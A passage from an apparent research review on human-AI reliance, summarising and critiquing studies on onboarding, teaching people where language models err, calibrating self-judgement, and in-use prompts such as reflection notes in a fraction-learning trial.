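Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, helped by an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

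| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. But people probably did not learn where the AI was weak, because the ten region descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Most described city streets and highways with cars, signs and varied weather. A simpler form of onboarding, with regions from an older method, reached 80.4% accuracy, and the 2-point gap between the two could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may explain much of the gain.

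Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions, and there was little to gain. Everyone, including people without onboarding, had already read a summary of GPT-3.5's accuracy in several subjects. GPT-3.5 did worst in global facts (42%), machine learning (43%) and moral scenarios (44%). People's average accuracy, according to the same summary, was 50%. If they were also right half the time in those three subjects, ignoring the AI there would gain them six to eight points in each, or about 1.5 points across all 14 subjects, which the experiment was too small to detect.

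Mozannar and colleagues also showed a recommendation beside each case to people who had received no onboarding. Their accuracy was 81.4% on traffic lights and 69.8% on exam questions, and neither figure differed significantly from the accuracy of people who had the AI without recommendations.

### Teaching people where language models fail

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed for exam questions. They judge whether a group of questions is worth teaching by two measures:

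Coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

Error ratio = the AI's wrong answers in the group ÷ its right answers in the group

For the tax chatbot, cross-border questions have a coverage of 30 ÷ 32.5, or 92%, and an error ratio of 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the AI is wrong at least one time in three. This minimum ignores the person's own ability. Someone who would get half of the questions wrong should still use an AI that gets a third of them wrong.

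Both models had groups of problems worth teaching users about, but the stronger model had fewer. On 4,900 school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five of these groups, containing 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, containing 11.2%. Someone who correctly solved every problem in that one group without GPT-4o would still face almost 90% of its errors. Stringham and colleagues excluded one skill with 0% accuracy from these figures as an outlier, although it should have been the easiest weakness to teach.

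Programs also had trouble finding the groups. A language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the known weak spots, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). IntegrAI never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages of 2.9 to 4.5.

Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mainly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. Participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (an effect size of 0.88). The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

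The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, two of GPT-3.5's worst subjects. People had apparently matched these questions to descriptions that did not fit them, like someone in the tax example mistaking cross-border questions for routine ones.

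Stringham and colleagues argue that predicting an AI's failures is a better test of teaching than final accuracy, because people may know not to use the AI on a question but be unable to answer it themselves. This fairly tests what people learned, but it does not show that they make better decisions.

Newer tools describe weaknesses more precisely. *EvalTree* (2025) lists skills that a language model lacks, such as using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships, and lets the user set how strict to be. But a long list would not suit a short course. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends telling people only about common or serious failures, in simple descriptions that help them decide what to do instead.

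### Errors with no describable pattern

Choosing examples carefully does not help if an AI is equally unreliable on every recognisable kind of question. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag ran into a version of this problem in 2021 when they analysed a leading question-answering model and found only a few small regions of error. This is partly why they used a simulated AI.

Inconsistent errors are a different matter. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into bias, where it goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where its answers change from one attempt to the next:

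Error = bias² + variance

People can still learn to avoid kinds of question on which an AI's errors are random. If the tax chatbot's cross-border answers were right 40% of the time at random, the adviser's rule would still give 82.5% accuracy. The method requires error rates to differ between kinds of question, but the AI doesn't have to get the same question wrong every time.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models fail more inconsistently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticises the measure Hägele and colleagues use, the share of error that comes from variance. If a model usually answers a question correctly, nearly all of its error on that question counts as variance, however rare the mistakes are. The largest models in two families were less consistent than the smallest by this measure, but more consistent by four alternative measures.

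### Updates that move the errors

A lesson about where an AI fails can become harmful when the AI improves. Suppose an update raises the tax chatbot's accuracy on cross-border questions from 40% to 90% but lowers it on routine ones from 95% to 80%. Its overall accuracy rises from 67.5% to 85%. If an adviser still follows the old rule, the adviser's accuracy falls from 82.5% to 75%, and accepting all of the chatbot's answers would now be better.

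Bansal and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in an experiment reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Workers sorted objects into defective and sound ones with help from an AI, and gradually learned when it made mistakes. Some then received an update that made the AI more accurate overall but introduced errors where it had been reliable, and their performance fell. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that performance eventually recovers as people learn the new pattern, but they may make avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

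Trainers cannot easily predict which correct answers will become wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied questions that one version of a language model answered correctly and the next got wrong. One such question, from an update of the Qwen models, was which animal is the loudest on Earth. No single warning sign predicted these errors across all tasks, and the questions were not simply the ones that had been hard for the old version. Trainers therefore have to test each new version and revise their lessons.

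Users may not realise that their knowledge of an AI is out of date. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures. But an adviser who regains trust in the chatbot still needs to know which questions it now gets wrong.

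### Vivid failures and overgeneralisation

A striking failure can lead people to generalize too far. If one absurd cross-border answer leads the tax adviser to reject everything the chatbot produces, accuracy is 70% instead of 82.5%. An impressive success could lead the adviser to accept everything, which would make accuracy 67.5%.

People seem inclined to generalise in this way. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalised more broadly from the failures of government AI systems than from human failures. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. That expectation makes it hard to teach people that a chatbot is excellent at one kind of tax question and poor at another.

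The difficulty of an example also affects what people conclude from it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people judge an AI's overall ability especially by its failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. This is often a sensible way to judge people, since someone who cannot add probably cannot do algebra, but an AI may fail at something easy and still be good at harder work. The effect may not be universal, since it did not clearly appear in Anthis and colleagues' diagram experiment.

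*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) used chemistry and logic questions to compare people's predictions about language models with their predictions about other people. When people expected a right answer, they got one more often from humans than from language models. A trainer who picks failures by intuition could therefore choose misleading examples.

As a precaution, trainers can pair each failure with a similar case that the AI gets right, as the 2021 lessons did at the edge of each region. Half of those learners still drew the wrong boundary, so trainers should also have people sort new cases and correct anyone who applies the rule too widely or too narrowly.

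## Training people to judge their own ability

To rely on an AI well, people need to know where it fails and how well they would do without it. An accountant may know that a chatbot gets 75% of a certain kind of question right, but to decide whether to accept its answers, they also need some idea of how often they would be right alone.

The table shows three people who know the AI is right 75% of the time but misjudge their own ability by 25 percentage points. They can't judge the AI's answers one by one, so they go with whichever they believe is more accurate, themselves or the AI.

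| Right when working alone | Believes they are right | What they do | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | Reject the AI's answers | 15 points |
| 90% | 65% | Accept the AI's answers | 15 points |
| 45% | 70% | Accept the AI's answers | None |

The first person relies on the AI too little because they are overconfident, and the second relies on it too much because they are underconfident. The third person is as overconfident as the first but loses nothing, because the AI is more accurate than even they believe themselves to be. Misjudging one's own accuracy does harm only if the AI's accuracy lies between one's actual accuracy and what one believes it to be. Training can therefore correct people's confidence without changing how they use AI, so researchers have to measure both.

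Correcting overconfidence can also raise over-reliance. If the first person learned their true ability and accepted every answer from the AI, they would accept all of its wrong answers, but their accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, found some evidence that self-judgement and reliance are linked. They asked 94 people to guess from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a simple statistical model. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely tended to over-rely on the advice more often (a correlation of 0.34) and also to under-rely on it more often (0.40). But these correlations do not show that misjudging oneself causes poor reliance. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes may be badly calibrated and also give more wrong answers, whatever the AI recommends. Experiments that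 try to change people's self-judgement are a better test.

### Overestimating one's results with AI

People who use AI have trouble judging how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with GPT-4o in a panel beside the problems. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem. On average, they got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they had got about 17 right.

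A second study with 452 people found the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, half of the participants worked without AI, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate self-assessment. Careless estimates are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

In the checking formula, this kind of overestimation makes a check seem less worthwhile than it is. Someone who gets 13 of 20 answers right but believes they got 17 right puts their error rate at 15% when it is 35%, so the benefit of a check seems less than half its actual size. Few participants seem to have checked much. Aalto University reports that most rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. A button in the software for copying each problem made this easy.

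Without AI, people who do badly on such tests tend to overestimate their scores the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. The effect disappeared among people using ChatGPT, probably in part because their scores depended less on their own skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people can normally learn something about their competence from the quality of their work, but not when AI lets a novice produce work that looks like an expert's.

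Students can also misjudge what they have learned. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that they had done worse in a later exam without it.

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy scores judged their own results less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge were more confident. This is a reason to doubt that a course on how AI works will also teach people to judge their own ability. But the finding is only a correlation, and the literacy scores came from a questionnaire. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test results.

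How much people overestimate their scores also depends on the AI. Today's leading models would get nearly all of these problems right, so someone who copied their answers and guessed 17 out of 20 would now underestimate their score. On harder tasks, though, people may still be unable to tell how well they and the AI have done.

### Predicting, answering and comparing

The most direct way to train self-judgement is to have people repeatedly predict how well they will do on a task, attempt it, and compare the result with their prediction. A trainer can instead ask for a confidence rating after each answer. Unlike a warning or encouragement, this practice can raise one person's confidence and lower another's.

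Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, tested this kind of training on the reminder task with coloured circles. All 116 participants first did nine rounds, five from memory and four with reminders. Before each round, half of them predicted what percentage of the special circles they would move correctly. Afterwards they saw their prediction, their result and whether they had overestimated, underestimated or correctly estimated their ability. Everyone then chose between memory and reminders in nine further rounds.

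| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from memory | 56% | 50% |
| Average error in judging own memory | 1 point too low | 15 points too low |
| Bias towards reminders | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The last row shows how many points below the break-even value people would still choose reminders, when each circle remembered unaided earned ten points. An unbiased person would score zero.

On average, the training stopped participants from underrating their memory, but it did not improve their offloading. Trained participants still chose reminders too often, if anything slightly more often than the other participants.

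One reason may be that the training corrected the group's average more than individuals' judgement. Trained participants' errors varied at least as much as untrained participants' errors, with a standard deviation of 19 points against 16. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, a typical trained participant was still about 15 points off, compared with about 18 for an untrained one. The trained group's average error was close to zero mainly because overconfident participants offset underconfident ones.

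Engeler and Gilbert suggest that the wish to avoid effort also played a part. Participants earned a flat $7.50, so they lost no money by taking the easier option.

Ngai and Gilbert therefore repeated the experiment with a £1 bonus for everyone who scored in the top half. They also shortened the training to five rounds, all done from memory, and changed the task to measure people's choices more precisely. In their first experiment, with 164 people, training reduced the average bias towards reminders from 1.6 to 0.8 and the typical error in judging one's own memory, in either direction, from 26 points to 16.

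This suggests that better self-judgement can improve offloading when people have a reason to care about the result. But everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the money made the difference.

A second experiment, with 416 people, tested which part of the loop mattered. The table gives the average size of people's errors, ignoring their direction.

| Training | Error in judging own memory | Distance from best use of reminders |
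|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 25 points | 2.4 |
| Practice and predictions | 28 points | 2.3 |
| Practice, predictions and results | 18 points | 1.9 |
| The same, plus a statement of over- or underestimation | 19 points | 2.0 |

Making predictions did not help people judge their memory before the main task unless they also saw their results. Telling them that they had been too confident or not confident enough added nothing, presumably because they could see this for themselves.

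The evidence that training improved offloading is weaker than the evidence that it improved self-judgement. The fully trained group used reminders slightly better than the untrained group, but only on a measure that ignores whether people set too many or too few, which Ngai and Gilbert had not specified in advance. On the measure they had specified, the fully trained group was slightly more biased towards reminders than the untrained group (1.1 against 0.8). Ignoring direction is reasonable when some people set too many reminders and others too few, since successful training would move them in opposite directions. But the result needs repeating because the measure was chosen later.

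Reminders also almost always worked in these experiments, so participants had to judge only their own ability. People who use a chatbot have to allow for its mistakes too.

### A tutorial for people who misjudge themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) tested whether a tutorial could correct people's self-assessment and improve their use of AI advice. For each logic question, the 249 participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. They answered six questions, then four, then another six, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right.

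About half of the participants received a tutorial on the middle four questions, which gave the correct answers and explained any mistakes they had made. The others answered the same questions without feedback.

In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had judged their score correctly. They got 45% of the questions right, but would have got 67% by accepting every answer from the AI. This fits the idea that overconfidence causes under-reliance, but the causation could also run the other way, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score and so makes their estimate more likely to be too high.

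Among people who misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions out of six to 1.1. How they used the AI depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves. The table shows how the measures of relative reliance described earlier changed from the first set of questions to the last.

| | 50 who had overestimated | 37 who had underestimated |
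|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI's right answer when wrong at first | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

People who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve, although the changes did not meet the paper's strict standard for statistical significance. People who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse by every measure in the table. The paper suggests that the tutorial made them feel superior to the AI, or made them less willing to rely on it by showing them its mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but only a third of the others, so the tutorial made it look less reliable than it was.

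However, both groups might have changed in this way without a tutorial, because unusually good or bad scores tend to be followed by more average ones. People can look like underestimators because they were lucky on the first set, or like overestimators because they were unlucky. Both groups' scores did move towards the overall average of 57%. The same effect could explain why their estimates became more accurate, because the analysis included only people whose first estimate had been wrong.

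The researchers could have checked this by comparing overestimators who took the tutorial with overestimators who didn't, and doing the same for underestimators. For each group, they report comparing only the same people before and after the tutorial. When they compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the last six questions. They suggest that the benefit to one group cancelled out the harm to the other, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either.

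### Comparing one's confidence with the AI's

A tutorial that shows people only their total score does not help them judge which answers to doubt. Ma and colleagues tried to help people match their confidence in each answer to how likely it was to be right. In their second study, 241 people guessed incomes without AI. One group had to think of reasons each guess might be wrong, and another could bet coins on each guess. A third group began with 20 practice cases. After each guess, they saw whether it was right and whether their confidence was appropriate, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A fourth group had no training.

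Thinking of reasons against their guesses and practising with feedback both improved people's calibration, but betting did not improve it significantly. People found thinking of reasons more mentally demanding. Those without training were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs. People who need this training may therefore not realise it.

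Ma and colleagues chose practice with feedback for their third study. The 117 participants made a guess, saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and then made a final guess. Training significantly reduced under-reliance and raised accuracy, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

Much of the benefit may have come from learning to guess incomes. Trained participants were already more accurate before they saw the AI's advice, with 78% of their first guesses right, compared with 75% for the AI. Because of how the study measured under-reliance, people who start with more right answers will usually score better even if they are no better at using advice. Training made no significant difference to a fairer measure, how often people ended up right after first disagreeing with the AI. A comparison group that saw the right answers during practice but gave no confidence ratings would help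 separate knowledge of incomes from self-knowledge.

Training made people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by choosing the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. This rule is sensible if both are well calibrated, but it fails when the AI is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. In those cases, trained people made more mistakes than untrained people.

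Even a well-calibrated AI often has low confidence in a right answer or high confidence in a wrong one. In the first study, the researchers chose ten cases where the AI was about 60% confident and ten where it was about 90% confident. It was right on six of the first ten and nine of the second. That left six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with high confidence, or 7 of the 20 cases. To catch these, people need some way to check the answer itself.

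Ma and colleagues compared whole groups, so their results do not show whether overconfident or underconfident people gained more. They found a clear drop in under-reliance on AI, but not in over-reliance.

### Knowing a strategy and using it

People also have to judge when using AI will stop them from learning. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo, 2026) compared two ways of teaching this to 126 first-year engineering students in Barcelona. Both classes lasted two hours. In one, students heard a lecture on good and bad ways to learn with AI. In the other, they heard a shorter explanation and then tried four exercises with Google's Gemini 2.5.

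Two exercises demonstrated good uses of AI. For example, students summarised an article themselves, then asked the AI what they had missed. The other two demonstrated bad uses, such as copying the AI's solution to a problem. After an unrelated task, students tried a similar problem without AI. They could then see how little they had learned from copying, much as people in the prediction exercises could see how well they remembered.

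The researchers gave students a questionnaire before the class, straight afterwards and five weeks later. It measured knowledge of effective strategies separately from regulation, which means planning, monitoring and adjusting how one uses AI. A student may know that writing a summary first helps them remember an article, but still paste the article into a chatbot when an essay is due. The table shows how much the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, had changed since before the class.

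| | Lecture | Hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, straight after | +0.05 | +0.38 |
| Knowledge, five weeks later | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Regulation, straight after | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Regulation, five weeks later | +0.11 | +0.16 |

The hands-on class produced a significantly larger immediate gain in knowledge, but five weeks later the two classes no longer differed significantly. The hands-on group had started with a lower knowledge score and caught up, rising from 3.55 to 3.80, while the lecture group's score stayed at 3.78. These scores don't support Benazet i Montobbio and colleagues' suggestion that the lecture group caught up through its own use of AI.

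Self-reported regulation rose significantly only in the hands-on class. This is weak evidence that exercises work better than lectures, because the gain was only 0.05 points larger than in the lecture class, and that difference was not significant. Benazet i Montobbio and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend hands-on teaching partly because it may help regulation develop.

The study was a quasi-experiment in which class schedules determined who received which lesson, so the classes may have differed in other ways. The hands-on class also lost more students by the final analysis (from 65 to 50) than the lecture class did (from 61 to 57). If the less diligent students dropped out of the hands-on class, its average could have risen without anyone improving.

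A more basic problem is that the study measured only what students said about themselves. Among the French school pupils, such self-reports were unrelated to how well they worked with a chatbot. The students in Barcelona also reported more engagement with AI after both classes, which could mean more learning or more copying.

Students might not change what they do even if their knowledge really improves. Engeler and Gilbert's participants had a better idea of their memory on average, but still chose the option that spared them effort. Similarly, a student who has learned that copying harms learning may still copy if all that matters that evening is handing in the work. To find out whether a class changes behaviour, researchers could wait a few weeks, give students an article to study with a chatbot open beside it, and record whether they write their own summary before asking the chatbot for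 one.

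## Feedback and prompts while people use AI

A message that appears while a student is using a chatbot might change what the student does more than a class taken weeks earlier. Such messages could train the student to keep working differently after the messages stop, or they could help only while they appear, as a satnav gets a driver to an address without teaching the route. Support that doesn't teach can still be useful if it stays on, as the coloured light did when it helped doctors notice wrong advice. But people switch between AI tools, and most of those tools will not have it.

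To find out whether feedback and prompts train people or only help while they are displayed, researchers have to test people without them. If the AI is also removed, the test shows whether people have learned the task, while a test with the AI still available shows whether they have learned to use it differently. Only one of the experiments below reports a test without the messages or the AI, and none reports a test with the AI but without the messages.

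### A note after every problem

*Designing Against Deskilling*, the fraction-arithmetic trial by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, tested two ways of getting people to ask an AI for fewer answers. The researchers ran it in August 2026 and analysed results from 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants solved ten practice problems, with an AI assistant in four of the five groups, and then six test problems without AI. By default the assistant explained the method or named the next step, and it gave the full answer only when asked. The researchers had supplied it with the solutions, so the risk was offloading rather than over-reliance.

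One group had only the assistant. A second group also read a short note after each practice problem, in three parts:

- "How you used the assistant" described what the person had asked for.
- "What that meant for your practice" explained which parts of the work they had done themselves.
- "Something to notice" raised a point about their own understanding, such as whether they could have named the first step.

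A language model wrote each note from the record of the person's chats. Its instructions included an example note for someone who had asked for a solution: "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". The instructions prohibited praise, blame and any advice to use the assistant less, because the researchers wanted to see what people would choose to do rather than whether they would follow advice.

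A third group earned 10 points for a right answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A fourth group had both the notes and this points scheme, and a fifth had no AI.

| | People | Asked for the full answer | Right in practice | Right in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
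| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and notes | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points scheme | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, notes and points scheme | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two groups that read notes with the two AI groups that did not. The notes multiplied the odds of asking for a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of solving a test problem by 1.51. For example, they would reduce one person's requests for answers from 30% of problems to about 17%, and raise another's test score from 60% to about 69%. The average request rate and test score each changed by only about 5 percentage points, because many people never asked for an answer, and many would have solved nearly all or nearly none of the test anyway. On average, people who read notes asked for about half an answer fewer over nine problems and solved a third of a problem more on the six-problem test.

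The evidence that the notes reduced requests is stronger than the evidence that they raised test scores. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for a change in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios are 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and 0.98 to 2.33 for test scores, so both only just reach 1, which would mean no effect. A simpler comparison of people's average scores found a clear fall in requests (5.1 points, interval 1.1 to 9.0), but the rise in test scores was uncertain (5.3 points, interval −0.1 to 10.7).

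The points scheme did not significantly change the odds that people asked for an answer (odds ratio 0.66) or solved a test problem (odds ratio 0.76). This is weak evidence about incentives in general, because people seem to have cared little about the points. Anyone with more than a 10% chance of solving a problem alone could expect to score more by trying it than by taking 1 point for a copied answer, yet this group still asked for 15% of the answers. The points had no cash value, and pay did not depend on performance.

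The scheme made people use the assistant less, but not more wisely. They asked for any kind of help on 23% fewer problems than the AI-only group, but when they did ask, they wanted the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people who read notes. They also found practice harder, rating their mental effort at 7.8 out of 9, compared with 7.2 for people who read notes and 7.6 for the AI-only group. Having to read a note after every problem therefore didn't visibly increase the effort people reported.

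### Was there any harm to prevent?

People who had only the assistant scored 62% on the test, and people who had no AI scored 65%. The difference was not significant, but the trial does not rule out that the assistant harmed learning. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 5, which includes the 6-point drop that Liu and colleagues found with fractions. People who also read notes did about as well as people without AI, so the notes may have prevented a loss, but they did not make practising with the assistant better than practising alone.

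Maier and colleagues suggest that the assistant did little harm because people had to ask for answers explicitly. Only 39% of the AI-only group ever asked, whereas 61% of the people in Liu's experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Another possible reason is that their participants knew an unaided test was coming. In Liu's experiments the AI disappeared without warning, so people had less reason to practise.

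### Different behaviour, same self-judgement

Calibration training tries to change behaviour by improving people's knowledge of their own ability. The notes seem to have changed behaviour without improving that knowledge. Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six problems they would solve. Every group underestimated its score, by between 0.5 and 0.9 problems on average. Metacognitive sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.76. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but both could easily have missed a small improvement, since each person answered only six test problems. The sensitivity figures also leave out 303 people who got everything right or everything wrong.

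The notes may have worked by interrupting a habit. Similar shares of people asked for at least one full answer with notes (38%) and with AI only (39%). But after asking for one answer, people who read notes asked for the next one as well 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who did not. The notes may also have made people feel watched, since even a neutral description of someone's chats after every problem reminds them that somebody is keeping a record. No group read notes of similar length on another subject, so the trial cannot show whether the effect came from the content of the notes, the feeling of being observed, or the pause itself.

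Copying fewer answers probably does not explain the whole rise in test scores. Across the AI groups, people who asked for 10 percentage points more of the answers had 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. Even if copying caused all of that difference, a 5-point fall in requests would raise the odds by only about 21%, less than the estimated 51%. Copying probably did not cause all of it, because people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask for answers. Either the notes also helped in another way, perhaps by making people study the solutions more closely, or the estimate is too high.

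People took the test right after practice, without the assistant or the notes. It therefore measured their skill with fractions, but not whether the notes had trained them to ask AI for fewer answers. To find that out, researchers would have to give them the same assistant a week later without any notes.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

AI companies have mostly tried to protect learning by changing what the AI does. ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode give hints and guiding questions instead of going straight to the answer. In the Turkish school trial, a similar tutor largely prevented harm to learning but taught pupils no more than a textbook did. A tutor may achieve more if teachers design it well. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed active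 learning in class.

The same paper cites a study of school English classes by Myung and colleagues as evidence that holding back answers can demotivate weaker students and make them depend on the system more. It also cites Kapoor and colleagues on students who get around such limits when an unrestricted AI is available. In older tutoring software, some students asked for hint after hint until the program revealed the answer, and they tended to learn less. A pupil using a tutoring mode can switch to an ordinary chatbot even faster, so these modes depend on the pupil wanting to learn or on a teacher controlling the computer.

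In another experiment by Maier and colleagues, people did a creative task with an AI that asked questions to draw out their own ideas instead of supplying ideas for them. The ideas were as good and people felt that the work was theirs, but it took more effort.

The assistant in the fraction trial is a compromise, because it offers guidance first but always gives the answer when asked. Having to ask is a small obstacle, but it may reduce how much people rely on the assistant. Research by Chiu and Gilbert suggests that people offload less when setting a reminder takes slightly more physical effort.

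### Prompts to reflect during a search

People who search with AI often stop after one fluent summary. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tested whether asking people questions about their own thinking would keep them searching. Forty students at the University of Texas at Austin had up to 25 minutes to research how AI affects education, using the AI search tool Perplexity, and take notes for an essay. For half of them, a researcher watched on Zoom and sent prompts at set moments. For example, if a student was pursuing only one point of view, the researcher might ask, "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?"

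| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Questions put to the AI | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Sources opened | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Pursued an idea with follow-up questions | 80% | 50% |
| Added ideas of their own to their notes | 55% | 35% |
| Minutes spent searching | 18.2 | 16.3 |

The rise in topics is the strongest result. The paper also reports a significant difference in follow-up questions, but it would not be significant under Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups of 20. The other differences could be due to chance. Researchers who ran the sessions also coded the searches, so they may have known who had received prompts when they counted the topics.

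The prompts added little time on average, partly because everyone had the same time limit. They may have affected time mainly by stopping students from giving up early. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who received them. Most students found the prompts helpful, but some said the prompts interrupted their thinking, and a few ignored them. When asked to summarise what they had learned, one student asked Perplexity for a summary and reworded it.

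*MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) used software instead of a researcher to monitor people and prompt them. The search tool showed a prompt about every two and a half minutes, once the person paused. People who were already opening sources or asking follow-up questions saw praise instead of an instruction to start. In an online experiment, 146 people researched either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to allow music in school exams, with or without prompts.

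The researchers measured how widely each person's questions ranged. A program turned each question into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers described earlier, and compared it with the average of that person's questions:

Query divergence = average of (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between a question's embedding and the average embedding. On the music topic, divergence was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without, a barely significant difference. On the social media topic, it was 0.26 with prompts and 0.23 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

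Even the higher score for music may partly reflect longer conversations rather than more varied questions, because the measure tends to rise with the number of questions. One question scores 0, two completely unrelated questions score about 0.29, and nine score about 0.67. People with prompts asked 9.3 questions about music on average, and people without them asked 6.0.

The prompts did not make people check the AI's answers noticeably more. People who saw them opened an average of 2.8 sources on each topic, compared with 2.6 and 2.5 without prompts. But they were significantly more confident in their final opinions. Singh and colleagues suggest that this reflects deeper engagement, but acknowledge that the confidence may not be justified. Talking to a chatbot for longer can make people more confident even when it is wrong, so the increase in confidence is as likely to be harmful as helpful.

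Neither experiment measured over-reliance, because neither recorded whether people accepted false statements. The researchers also did not test how people searched after the prompts stopped. The MetaCues participants took a test of what they had learned, but the researchers left the results for later work.

### Deciding first, or waiting

Doctors and pilots have long used routines that slow down their judgement, such as checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Designers of AI tools can make people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or make them wait before acting on the AI's answer.

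Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people over-relied on AI significantly less with forcing functions than when the AI simply explained its recommendations. But there was a trade-off between how well people did with a design and how much they liked and trusted it, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction will tend to remove the ones that help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says that too little friction has no effect, while too much adds mental load and may make people do worse.

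The designs most helped people who enjoy thinking problems through, although Shaw and Nave found that such people were already less likely to follow wrong advice. Forcing functions may therefore give the least help to the people most likely to follow it. In the fraction trial, people who dislike effortful thinking asked for more answers, but the notes did not help them significantly less than others.

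Many of the experiments described earlier made everyone decide before seeing the AI's advice, and people still accepted a lot of wrong advice, so deciding first does not solve over-reliance. Getting people to accept less wrong advice is not enough either. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) for the finding that researchers can often reduce over-reliance but have much more trouble getting people to rely on AI appropriately.

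### Help that depends on the user's trust

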